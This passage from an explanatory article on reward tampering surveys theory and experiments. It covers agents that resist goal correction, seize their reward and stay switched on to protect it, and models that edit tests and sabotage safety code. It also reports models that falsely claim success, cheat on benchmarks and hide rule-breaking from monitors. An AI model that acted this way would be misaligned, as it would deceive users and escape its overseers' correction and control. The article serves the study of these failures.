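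Losses from wrong knowledge do not accumulate in this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. It keeps pursuing its nearly correct goal well and rejects changes to itself that look worse by that goal. Tětek and colleagues find the same for errors in the agent's model of the world and in its discount factor.

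These are worst cases, for an agent with unlimited access to its own policy and nobody to correct it. They do not predict how fast a real agent would deteriorate. But any real agent will make some optimisation errors, so the original guarantee can't be extended to agents that are only close to perfect. The outlook might be better if people could correct the agent when it drifts, but a realistic agent has a reason to resist correction.

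### Judging the future by the present reward

The idea behind the realistic agent is older than these theorems. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical problem solver that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with a program for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, rewards, initial code and whatever is known about its environment. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove that making one now would bring higher utility than leaving the code as it is, and the machine makes the rewrite only once it has such a proof. The utility of leaving the code as it is includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine doesn't simply take the first small improvement.

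The proof uses the machine's current utility function, so a rewrite that sets the utility function to 1 fails the test unless the current function rates its consequences higher. The machine can't use improvements it can't prove, and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that there will always be some true statements it can't prove. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much either.

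*Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) looks more closely at how a system can prove things about its successors. If the agent's reasoning system is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if it is too weak, the agent can't approve even obviously good ones.

Everitt and colleagues, in their 2021 work on reward tampering, keep Schmidhuber's way of judging the future but do not require a proof. A standard agent at step k plans to maximise the sum of its observed rewards R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over later steps t. Their agent instead maximises the sum of

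R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

so it applies the parameters stored now to every future state. They call this *current-reward-function optimisation*.

On the grid of rocks and diamonds, a standard agent gains by flipping the diamond parameter. An agent that judges outcomes by the faulty parameters stored at the start has nothing to gain by flipping it and then fetching the diamond, because those parameters give the diamond a value of −1. Two rocks and a diamond are worth only 2 − 1 = 1, while the rocks alone are worth 2.

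### Resisting or accepting correction

An agent of this kind may still pursue different things at different times. For example, it may push rocks into the goal area and then, after its user corrects it, push them out to make room for diamonds. Designers have to decide whether the agent should take such changes into account when it plans.

One option is an agent that plans around future changes to its goal. In the causal influence diagram it has this path:

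A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The agent's first action affects the reward parameters at step 2, which determine what it will try to do at that step. It judges the resulting state by its present goal, so it can best make its later actions serve that goal by preserving it. This is the same agent that was called "realistic" in 2016. On the grid, it avoids both the parameter squares and the user, and it gathers rocks, which is the wrong task.

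The other option is an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function. It chooses each action as if its current reward function would also determine all its later actions. When it plans, the later parameters therefore have no effect on the reward it is planning for, so it has no reason to change them or to keep them from changing. On the grid, it neither avoids the user nor goes out of its way to flip a parameter. It receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended.

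This agent closely resembles the ignorant agent, and the indifference that left the ignorant agent open to self-damage lets a user correct this one. Everitt and colleagues therefore don't prefer one design in every case. An agent that plans around changes to its reward function will protect the function from accidents, while one that ignores such changes will let the user make them. If designers are unsure that they have specified the reward correctly, as they usually should be, letting the user change it seems more valuable, but they would then have to prevent accidental damage by other means.

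The choice may also follow from the learning algorithm without anyone intending it. Everitt and colleagues cite earlier analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, naturally plan around changes. Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best next action by its current estimates, may ignore them.

### What the remedy assumes

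The causal analysis depends on three assumptions, each of which means that certain arrows are missing from the diagram.

The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it does not directly affect the world outside the agent. It is not private when agents can read each other's reward functions before they make a deal. An agent could then get better terms by installing a reward function that makes it keep its promises, and those terms may be worth having even when judged by its old reward function.

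The reward function must also be *uninformative*, meaning that it gives the agent no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, an agent that plans around changes might alter its reward function to learn something useful from the user's reaction, such as how closely anyone is watching. This assumption is unnecessary for an agent that ignores changes, because it plans as though it will never observe its later reward functions.

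Finally, rewards must be *state-based*. The reward for a future step may depend on the state of the world at that step, but not on which reward function the agent will have by then. A bonus for having the latest version of the reward function would break this assumption. The agent's current reward function would then reward it for forging the version number. A penalty for any change to the reward function would also break the assumption, and would give the agent a reason to stop its user from correcting the function.

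Even when all three hold, the remedy addresses only changes to the reward function. An agent that applies its current reward function to future camera images can still cover the camera. Ring and Orseau make the same point about the Gödel machine, which would not stop an agent from using the delusion box.

### A test with trained agents

For years this remedy existed mainly as theory. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned it into a training method and tested it on small simulated tasks. The agents can't edit their own code. The method instead treats learning from a new experience as a possible change of goal, and lets the agent learn from it only if the result looks no worse by the agent's current values.

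It works with algorithms that store experiences in a memory called a replay buffer and train on samples from it. Each experience records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent has a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow. The agent starts with a set of experiences that contain no hacking. Each new experience then goes through these steps.

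1. The program compares the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, it stores the experience and training continues.
2. If they differ, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, usually 5,000 in the grid tasks. Only one copy trains on the new experience.
3. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with the present reward model and value function, which it keeps fixed for the comparison.
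4. It stores the new experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the task.

The score for a run of n steps is the discounted sum of predicted rewards plus the estimated value of what follows:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ

Here each r is a prediction of the reward model and Q is the value function's estimate at the end of the run.

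The researchers used seven tasks, each with a way to gain reward that did not serve the intended goal.

| Task | Intended goal | Source of unintended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upward | A cell that pays 5 points but leads the agent to push the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a penalty cell | The penalty applies only when a supervisor is present |
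| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds and not rocks | A switch that changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | A hidden button that pays 50 points when the arm stays near it |
| Ant | Make a four-legged robot walk forward | A sensor fault that pays a bonus for hard contact with the ground at speed |
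| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged robot run forward | A sensor fault that pays a bonus for keeping the front low at speed |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent may flip the switch and receive 10 points for a rock when its reward model predicted −1. The copy that trains on this experience learns to deliver rocks. The current reward model still counts rocks as a loss, so that copy scores lower and the program discards the experience.

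Opryshko and colleagues ran their method ten times per task and did the same with the same learning algorithms without the check, an agent that stopped learning after the initial training, and an agent trained directly on the intended reward. Without the check, the algorithms learned to hack. In all seven tasks, the new method did about as well on the intended reward as the agent trained on it, although the new method never received that reward. The agent that had stopped learning did much worse in the three robot tasks, so the method did more than preserve what the agent already knew.

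The result is less striking when compared with that of a simpler method, in which the researchers fixed the reward model after the initial training and let the agent keep learning from its predictions without checking new experiences. This agent matched the one trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of its ten runs ended below the worst run of the agent trained on the intended reward. It also failed in Tomato Watering, but the full method had extra help there, so the two are not comparable on that task. Most of the protection therefore came from judging behaviour by a reward model that the hacks had not yet influenced, and the evidence that the two-copy check adds to this comes largely from one task.

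In another variation, the program compared the agent before and after a single training step. This did not reliably prevent hacking, because the agent's behaviour changed only after its value function had come to favour the hack, and by then the reward model favoured it too. The program was in effect evaluating the change by the changed goal, as a hedonistic agent does. Replacing the reward for a rejected experience with a large penalty also worked less well than discarding the experience. The penalties taught both copies of the agent to avoid the hack, so comparing them no longer identified the experiences that would encourage it.

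If the score of each copy is within ε of its true value under the intended reward, the program is guaranteed to reject any experience that makes the trained copy worse by more than 2ε, and never to reject one that makes the copy better by more than 2ε. With the settings used in most of the grid tasks, γ = 0.95 and runs of 30 steps, ε is at most about 15.7 times the largest error in the reward model plus 0.21 times the largest error in the value function. Nothing ensures these errors are small, particularly in situations unlike the initial training. In Absent Supervisor, the check became less reliable when the researchers increased the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten, although this changed only what the agent saw.

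The initial experiences have to be free of hacking. For the grid tasks, the researchers collected them in versions with the hack removed, and for the robots they relied on random movement being unlikely to trigger the hack. In Box Moving, 300 steps of initial training were enough for every run to succeed, but without any, the method did no better than the unprotected algorithm. The method would not have helped with the boat race in CoastRunners either, because an agent that has already learned to value the targets has no reason to reject experiences of hitting them.

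The method also needs a way to predict what each copy would do. In most tasks the researchers used the true simulation, though a learned model worked in Box Moving. Tomato Watering was the one clear case of input tampering by delusion. To handle it, they had to supply a model that tracked the real tomatoes instead of what the agent saw from inside the bucket. On the robot tasks, the checks made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

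Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial reward model can entrench bad preferences. The check cannot distinguish a hack from a correction when both would lead to behaviour that the current reward model scores lower. If the designers found a mistake and began sending better rewards, the program could discard the experiences that would teach the agent the right task, and so resist correction in the same way as the theoretical agent that plans around changes to its goal.

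## Whether a system trained on reward will come to want reward

Theorists who study reward tampering usually define their agents as reward maximisers. A real system gets its behaviour from training, which does not directly specify a goal. The trained system may choose actions for their expected effect on its reward, which is roughly what researchers mean when they say that a system wants reward. Or it may have learned habits and aims that happened to score well during training, in which case it might not take an easy opportunity to raise its reward.

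### The number on the box

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward even if nobody had rewarded it for tampering. They imagine a box that somehow measures how good the state of the world is and displays the result as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent must learn from experience what its reward depends on.

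Suppose a camera reads the number shown on a box, and an agent receives that reading as its reward. Two explanations fit everything the agent has experienced: its reward is the number the box shows, or it is the number the camera reads. The camera has only ever seen the box, so the two numbers have always matched, and more data of the same kind will not show which explanation is right. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.3. It receives a reward of 1 instead of 0.3, so it rejects the box explanation. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees.

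The same ambiguity arises when a person sends the reward. From a large reward, the agent could conclude that the person liked something about the world, or that the person was satisfied simply because the reward was sent. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the second explanation.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does, so it will consider the camera explanation.
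2. It plans under uncertainty and weighs what an experiment costs against what it could gain from the answer.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the box explanation.
4. The experiment costs little, whichever explanation is true.
5. An agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including control of its reward.
6. If people try to stop it, a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat them, provided that winning is possible at all.

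Experimenting can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera explanation is unlikely. Suppose it gives that explanation a probability of 1 in 100, earns 0.6 per step from honest work, and has 1,000 steps left. If the explanation is true, tampering adds 0.4 per step, or about 400 in total. The expected gain is therefore about 4, so the agent should run any experiment that loses less than 4 in reward.

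The assumption about bias is less likely to hold in a simple environment. For a program that only plays chess, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler explanation than one involving a computer in a room, which the program may never consider. An agent that must understand offices, cameras and people to do its job lacks this protection.

Cohen and colleagues also discuss several kinds of agent that might avoid the problem, though they have concerns about each. A *myopic* agent counts only near-term rewards, so tampering may take too long to be worthwhile. An agent that imitates people should tamper about as often as they do. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions a person might take. If that fraction is 1 percent, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as the person to take any given action, so it would try a scheme that a person tries once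 in a million times at most once in ten thousand. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent receives no reward signal and infers people's goals from their behaviour, but that evidence also reaches it through a physical channel, which it could mistake for the goal.

The remaining approach is risk aversion. An earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), describes an agent that considers every sufficiently probable explanation of its reward and judges each plan by the least favourable one. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 under either explanation, while tampering earns 1 if the camera determines the reward and 0.1 if the operators' satisfaction does. An ordinary agent would benefit from finding out which is true. The pessimistic agent values tampering at 0.1 and never tries it. This works only while the agent finds the operators' satisfaction a probable enough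 explanation to consider, and the same caution will deter the agent from useful actions whose results it can't predict.

### Staying switched on

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) restates the argument and connects it with self-preservation. An agent that has seized control of its reward will lose that control if people notice and repair the system or switch it off, so it has a reason to keep running and to stop people from interfering.

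A calculation shows how strong this reason can be. With a discount factor of 0.99, honest work that earns a reward of 0.6 per step is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60 in total. Suppose tampering raises the reward to 1 per step but gives people a 5 percent chance at each step of noticing and permanently shutting the agent down. Tampering is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 17. If the agent can also prevent the shutdown, tampering is worth 100. An agent that plans this far ahead does best to work honestly while people can still stop it and to tamper once they can't, so people can infer little from its good behaviour about what it will do later.

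An agent that wants reward has a reason to use more resources to protect it as long as there is any chance of losing it. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's summary of the 2022 argument, describes the extreme outcome, in which the agent outcompetes people for energy and leaves none for growing food.

However, self-preservation would not by itself prove that a system wants reward. Bengio observed in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Language models also learn by imitating human writing, in which self-preservation is a pervasive theme.

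### Turner's objection

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes the underlying assumption that training on reward produces an agent that pursues reward. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would readily take the reward without eating the pizza.

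Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The button runs the learning program, which strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Those computations dealt with rubbish, grasping and bins. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so training has strengthened nothing that would lead it to do so. Under REINFORCE, the network need not receive the reward as an input. The agent with the camera, by contrast, treats each reward as evidence about what it should pursue.

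Even if the robot understands exactly what pressing the button would do, it will still judge the press by what it cares about now. If that is tidying, the press is worth nothing to it. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it could train the robot to press again and tidy less. A realistic agent refuses to rewrite its chess goal for the same reason. If Turner is right, a system could become very capable and understand its own training without ever wanting to tamper for reward, though it might still try to influence its operators for some other aim.

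One reply is that Turner's claim holds only for some training methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports an argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do target reward. For example, AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, searches ahead for moves that lead to a win, which earns it reward. In September 2023 Turner added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the more elaborate PPO. These methods adjust the policy directly and don't learn a model of the environment to plan with. Developers have trained many language models this way, so the narrower claim still covers important systems.

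Even these methods might produce a system that pursues reward. Redwood Research's openly speculative analysis, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, calls reward-seeking plausible because it is a simple goal that generalises well across training. A model trained on thousands of tasks could learn separate habits for each, or it could learn to work out what gets a high score, which also helps on unfamiliar tasks. A language model has read about graders and unit tests before this training begins, so it doesn't have to discover the idea of being scored. The analysis places reward-seekers in a wider family of *fitness-seekers*, which also includes systems that want training to reinforce each of their actions and systems that want developers to deploy them, whatever reward they get.

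Some people who accept much of Turner's view doubt that it is very reassuring. His follow-up essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, argues that a model that cheats on a test has found an unintended solution and was not necessarily seeking the reward itself. A commenter agrees that o3, an OpenAI model, would probably not short-circuit its own reward if it could. The commenter thinks it wants to "solve the task", at least in some coding contexts, but that this task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, and can include tampering with the testing code. If newer models want this more strongly, training on reward could become unsafe for much the same reasons as if they wanted the reward itself.

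### Changing what a model believes about its scorer

When the scorer rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues reward behaves like one that pursues the intended goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed about their scorer. The method had three steps.

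1. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. According to these documents, the scorer prefers one style of code and another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used the style.

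The styles were choices with no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop. The documents described only what each party liked, never how AI models behave, so the model could not copy a described behaviour. It also mattered that the scorer and another party had opposing preferences, because a model that learns only that the scorer likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too and write them to please users. The researchers saw this in early trials.

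The prompt did not include the preferences, because a capable model might recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

If R is the rate at which a copy uses the style, the measure is the difference in log-odds between the copies:

ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

Here R₁ is the rate when the scorer prefers the style, and R₂ is the rate when the scorer prefers the opposite. A positive result means the model follows the scorer's preference.

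To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the scorer, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version that should have favoured users leaned slightly towards the scorer. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and the original model's lean towards the scorer. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that the sign of a single result may be misleading, so changes between versions of the same model are better evidence.

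They then compared four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the scorer more strongly, though the rise was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, so the later checkpoints were not just more responsive to anything the documents told them.

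In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by using it. One set of documents said that the scorer rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed this.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the scorer rewards finishing | Broken promises if the scorer rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
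|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model already broke its promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the scorer rewards finishing did not make it dishonest. It became mostly honest after learning that the scorer rewards honesty, which suggests that its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the scorer to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

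Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to edit tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average shift towards the scorer's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the trained version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results count against the view that training of this kind leaves a model indifferent to reward. They don't quite show a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because a model gives up almost nothing by switching to quotation marks that score higher, and one that breaks a promise still finishes its task. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, visible metadata revealed that the scorer rewarded even ones, and a late o3 checkpoint chose to satisfy the scorer. The researchers hand-picked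 that transcript, so it doesn't show how common such choices are.

The measure also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. The evidence of a rise comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The invented documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs.

### A deliberately trained reward-seeker

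Anthropic researchers tried to produce a reward-seeking model for *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, published in August 2026. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, launched unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring.

The researchers concluded that the system sought reward within the current episode. They found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the episode, tried to preserve itself or sabotaged research. This fits the exception for myopic agents, because a system that gains nothing after an episode has little reason to protect itself. Such a system could still have a reason to resist interruption during a long task.

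Hacker-Opus tampered in pursuit of reward, which supports part of the argument for tampering, but it did not show the long-term planning that would make tampering catastrophic. The study shows what a high rate of reward hacking can produce, but because Anthropic chose environments it knew were hackable, it does not show how often ordinary training has the same result.

### When breaking a rule pays

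Training can also favour harmful behaviour in a system that has no concept of reward. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn a reward for accomplishing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects that they broke a safety rule. In the simplest version, the mission is worth M, the agent succeeds with probability p if it respects the rule and q if it breaks it, and the monitor catches a violation with probability d and imposes a penalty L. The expected rewards are:

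Respecting the rule: pM

Breaking the rule: qM − dL

Breaking the rule yields more reward on average whenever (q − p)M is greater than dL. Suppose M = 1, p = 0.4, q = 0.9, d = 0.1 and L = 2. Respecting the rule then yields 0.4 on average and breaking it yields 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so training favours the violation. A penalty above 5 would reverse this. But if the agent gets better at evading the monitor and d falls to 0.02, the penalty has to exceed 25. More training can therefore make the agent less safe, as Baum warns.

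Turner's objection has less force against this analysis, which is about the behaviour that training strengthens rather than what the system wants. But training can strengthen only what the system does, so some violations must first occur and escape detection.

An agent in this position does better by treating a safety rule as an obstacle than as evidence of what people want. Baum argues that, even if nobody scores the agent's reasoning, training can also favour *motivated reasoning*, in which the agent argues its way to a convenient conclusion. If a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, REINFORCE strengthens both a rewarded violation and the argument before it that the rule doesn't apply.

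*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found such reasoning in models that had been trained to follow rules of conduct and were then rewarded for answering harmful requests. The models kept their rules but interpreted them more narrowly, for instance by noting that a request was about crime but not violence. A model without the added character training, gpt-oss-20b, often gave no justification. The excuses appeared in the written reasoning, where a monitor could look for them. When training rewarded test-cheating instead, however, the character training may have made rule-breaking harder to spot.

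Separate alignment training may not solve the problem, because an agent that can tell it apart from task training can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) similarly argues that under any training that penalises only noticed violations, a model that complies only when someone would notice gets the same penalties as one that always complies, but can also collect rewards from unnoticed violations. A bias towards simple solutions might still favour constant compliance, since it doesn't require judging who is watching. However, pretrained models already have some ability to make that judgement, which favours selective compliance.

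Penalties also reflect the stakes of the training tasks. With the numbers above, a penalty of 6 deters the violation. If the agent later encounters a goal worth 100 times as much to it, breaking the rule gains it 50, and a penalty of 6 would not deter it even if detection were certain.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, finds that the effect of a penalty depends on how hard the task is. In his model, when the system fully expects to solve a task, penalising the cheating that gets caught can be enough to make it work honestly. When the task is harder, the same penalty can replace open cheating with concealed cheating, if concealment is less of a burden than the penalty it avoids and still leaves the system better off than honest work. When the task is unsolvable and both cheating and hiding it take little effort, only near-certain detection deters concealment.

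Hochberg considers adding two measures to a penalty, neither of which always favours concealment. One withdraws the reward for cheating, and the other rewards honest reports that a task can't be solved. The size of the reward for honest reports matters. With a penalty of 6 in the earlier example, breaking the rule earns 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 on average, which is less than the 0.4 from honest work on a solvable task but more than the 0 from honest work on an unsolvable one. A reward of 0.35 for an honest report would make honesty the better choice in both cases. A reward of 0.5 would give the system a reason to report both kinds of task as unsolvable, including those it had a 40 percent chance of solving, unless the scorer could tell the difference.

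## What language models have been observed to do

Language models have rewritten the code that scores them, misled their scorers about what they had done, and exploited loopholes in scorers without altering them. Only the first two are reward tampering. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents coding tasks that an agent can cheat on either by editing the test files, which is tampering, or by hard-coding the answers the tests expect, which exploits a loophole.

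A successful cheat reinforces the habit of cheating only if the model is being trained at the time. In an evaluation the parameters stay fixed, so the cheat misleads only the people who rely on the score. An evaluation can reveal a habit that earlier training produced, but it rarely shows which part of the training produced it.

### From flattery to an edited reward function

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) gave the first demonstration that a language model would tamper with its reward function without having practised it. They tested whether a model that had learned easy kinds of reward hacking would move on to tampering by itself. They took an early Claude model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful and trained it on a curriculum in which each stage rewarded a more serious kind of gaming. The model first earned reward by agreeing with a user's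 politics, and then by flattering a user's work. Later it could raise its score by falsifying the checklist that recorded which tasks it had completed.

In the final environment, the model received an ordinary request along with access to what looked like its own training code, including the function that computed its reward. The code was a mock-up, so editing it did not affect the model's real reward. The researchers never trained the model in this environment, so any tampering there had to carry over from the earlier stages.

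The model trained on the curriculum rewrote the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14 percent. In 7 of those 45, it also altered the code that would have exposed the change. The original model never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the trained model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times.

Denison and colleagues then retrained the model to behave well in the early environments. The flattery almost disappeared, and tampering became rarer but did not stop. Mixing ordinary conversations into the curriculum and rewarding harmless answers in them did not prevent tampering either.

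The experiment's relevance to real systems is open to dispute. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies, assessing whether each measured what it was meant to, covered all of it, and would carry over to real use. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible". They accepted that models had generalised from simple gaming to tampering and that standard remedies had not removed the tampering, but noted that the rates were low and that nobody had confirmed the same progression under natural conditions. None of the 19 studies scored high on carrying over to real use.

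The criticism is fair, because the researchers chose every stage of the curriculum and put the reward function within the model's reach. But the verdict is about the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of tampering. It also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and stronger evidence has appeared since.

### Changing the tests during training

Anthropic's *From Shortcuts to Sabotage* (November 2025) came closer to natural conditions by using coding environments from the company's own production training. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on such tasks, then trained it on environments they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to make the test program report success whether or not its code worked. This tampered with the scorer's output and, unlike the edits in the mock-up, earned real reward.

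Once the model was cheating successfully in more than 2 percent of episodes, its results worsened on all six of the researchers' tests for other kinds of misbehaviour. Its results did not worsen in a comparison run that discouraged cheating. When the researchers asked the model to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time, although its training had never rewarded sabotage.

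Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, as Rogero notes. A remedy called *inoculation prompting* worked better. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so a model that cheats is following instructions. The model still learns to cheat, but this leads to much less misbehaviour of other kinds. Researchers do not fully understand why this works, and later work has found cases where it does not fully protect against such misbehaviour.

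The study's documents described the cheats to the model in advance, but models can also find cheats without such help. Rogero quotes notes that OpenAI models wrote during training. One model's notes include the idea of making a verification function always return true, and another's include a plan to skip the real computation because the tests checked only the final result.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked how such a cheat developed from the first training step. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems. A response earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested doing so.

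Both models went through the same three phases in all five repetitions of the experiment:

1. For about the first 10 steps, they often rewrote the tests but gained little, because they wrote new tests that their own programs failed.
2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success on the medium and hard ones.
3. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with statements that could not fail. This soon became their main strategy.

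Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because honest solutions earned reward too rarely. When they switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them honestly, while the weaker Llama model still returned to cheating. The fewer correct solutions they allowed to count towards each update, the sooner both models returned to cheating. Hochberg's model of penalties also predicts that hard tasks favour cheating, but here the cause was which behaviour the reward had a chance to reinforce.

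Wu and Tang also measured "shortcut" activity inside the models. They compared the internal activity produced by pairs of everyday sentences, one of which described taking a shortcut, and used the average difference as their measure. A randomly chosen response that rewrote the tests scored higher on this measure than a randomly chosen honest one 97 percent of the time. Similar measures for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked the cheating less closely. In these models, rewriting the tests seems to have been more like taking an easy route than trying to fool somebody. Wu and Tang suppressed the cheating more reliably by lowering the reward for responses with high shortcut scores than by removing the shortcut activity while the model was writing.

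The paper does not present the open test function as typical of production systems, where restricting access to the tests would be simpler. The experiment is better evidence of how a model comes to tamper when it has the opportunity than of how often that opportunity arises.

### False reports of success

When a person scores a system's work, they may rely partly on the system's own description of what it did. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real projects. Severe cases of overstating success appeared in about 2 percent of sessions, or roughly 170, and severe cases of evading monitoring or review appeared at about the same rate.

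In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. When it couldn't get one of them to pass, it deleted that test and falsely told the user, who was judging the result, that the conversion was complete. Other agents claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work when it had not, or reasoned that they should not disable a test and then disabled it anyway.

These sessions took place outside training and benchmarks, so researchers can't be accused of building the temptation into the task. The agents received no reward for misleading anyone. They were probably repeating habits from training, where confidently reporting success may often have earned a good score, but the transcripts are not enough to confirm this.

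### Finding the answer instead of working it out

In most of the cheating that evaluators report, the model finds the correct answer somewhere and submits it, without tampering with the scorer. NIST, the United States standards agency, gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real bugs in open-source software. Developers have already fixed those bugs, so an agent that can access a newer version of the code can copy the fix.

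Estimates of how often models cheat have risen sharply. When NIST tested models on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, it found three cases of GPT-5 using an online solution to solve a task, one of o3 doing so, and none for the other models. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 security tasks under three prompts and had each of the 1,518 runs checked individually. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. All but one of the models cheated. Newer models and closer checking may both have contributed to the higher figure.

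Telling models not to cheat helped only partly. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. However, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under such a prompt than without it. The models also searched the web less and probed the testing system more, so the remaining cheating shifted toward the scorer.

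Rogero collects several cases from 2026 in which models went to considerable trouble to find an answer. In independent runs of a web-research test, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and tried to recover the encrypted answers. Anthropic documented two successes and sixteen failures. The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a coding benchmark, and the auditor judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63 percent of the successful attempts.

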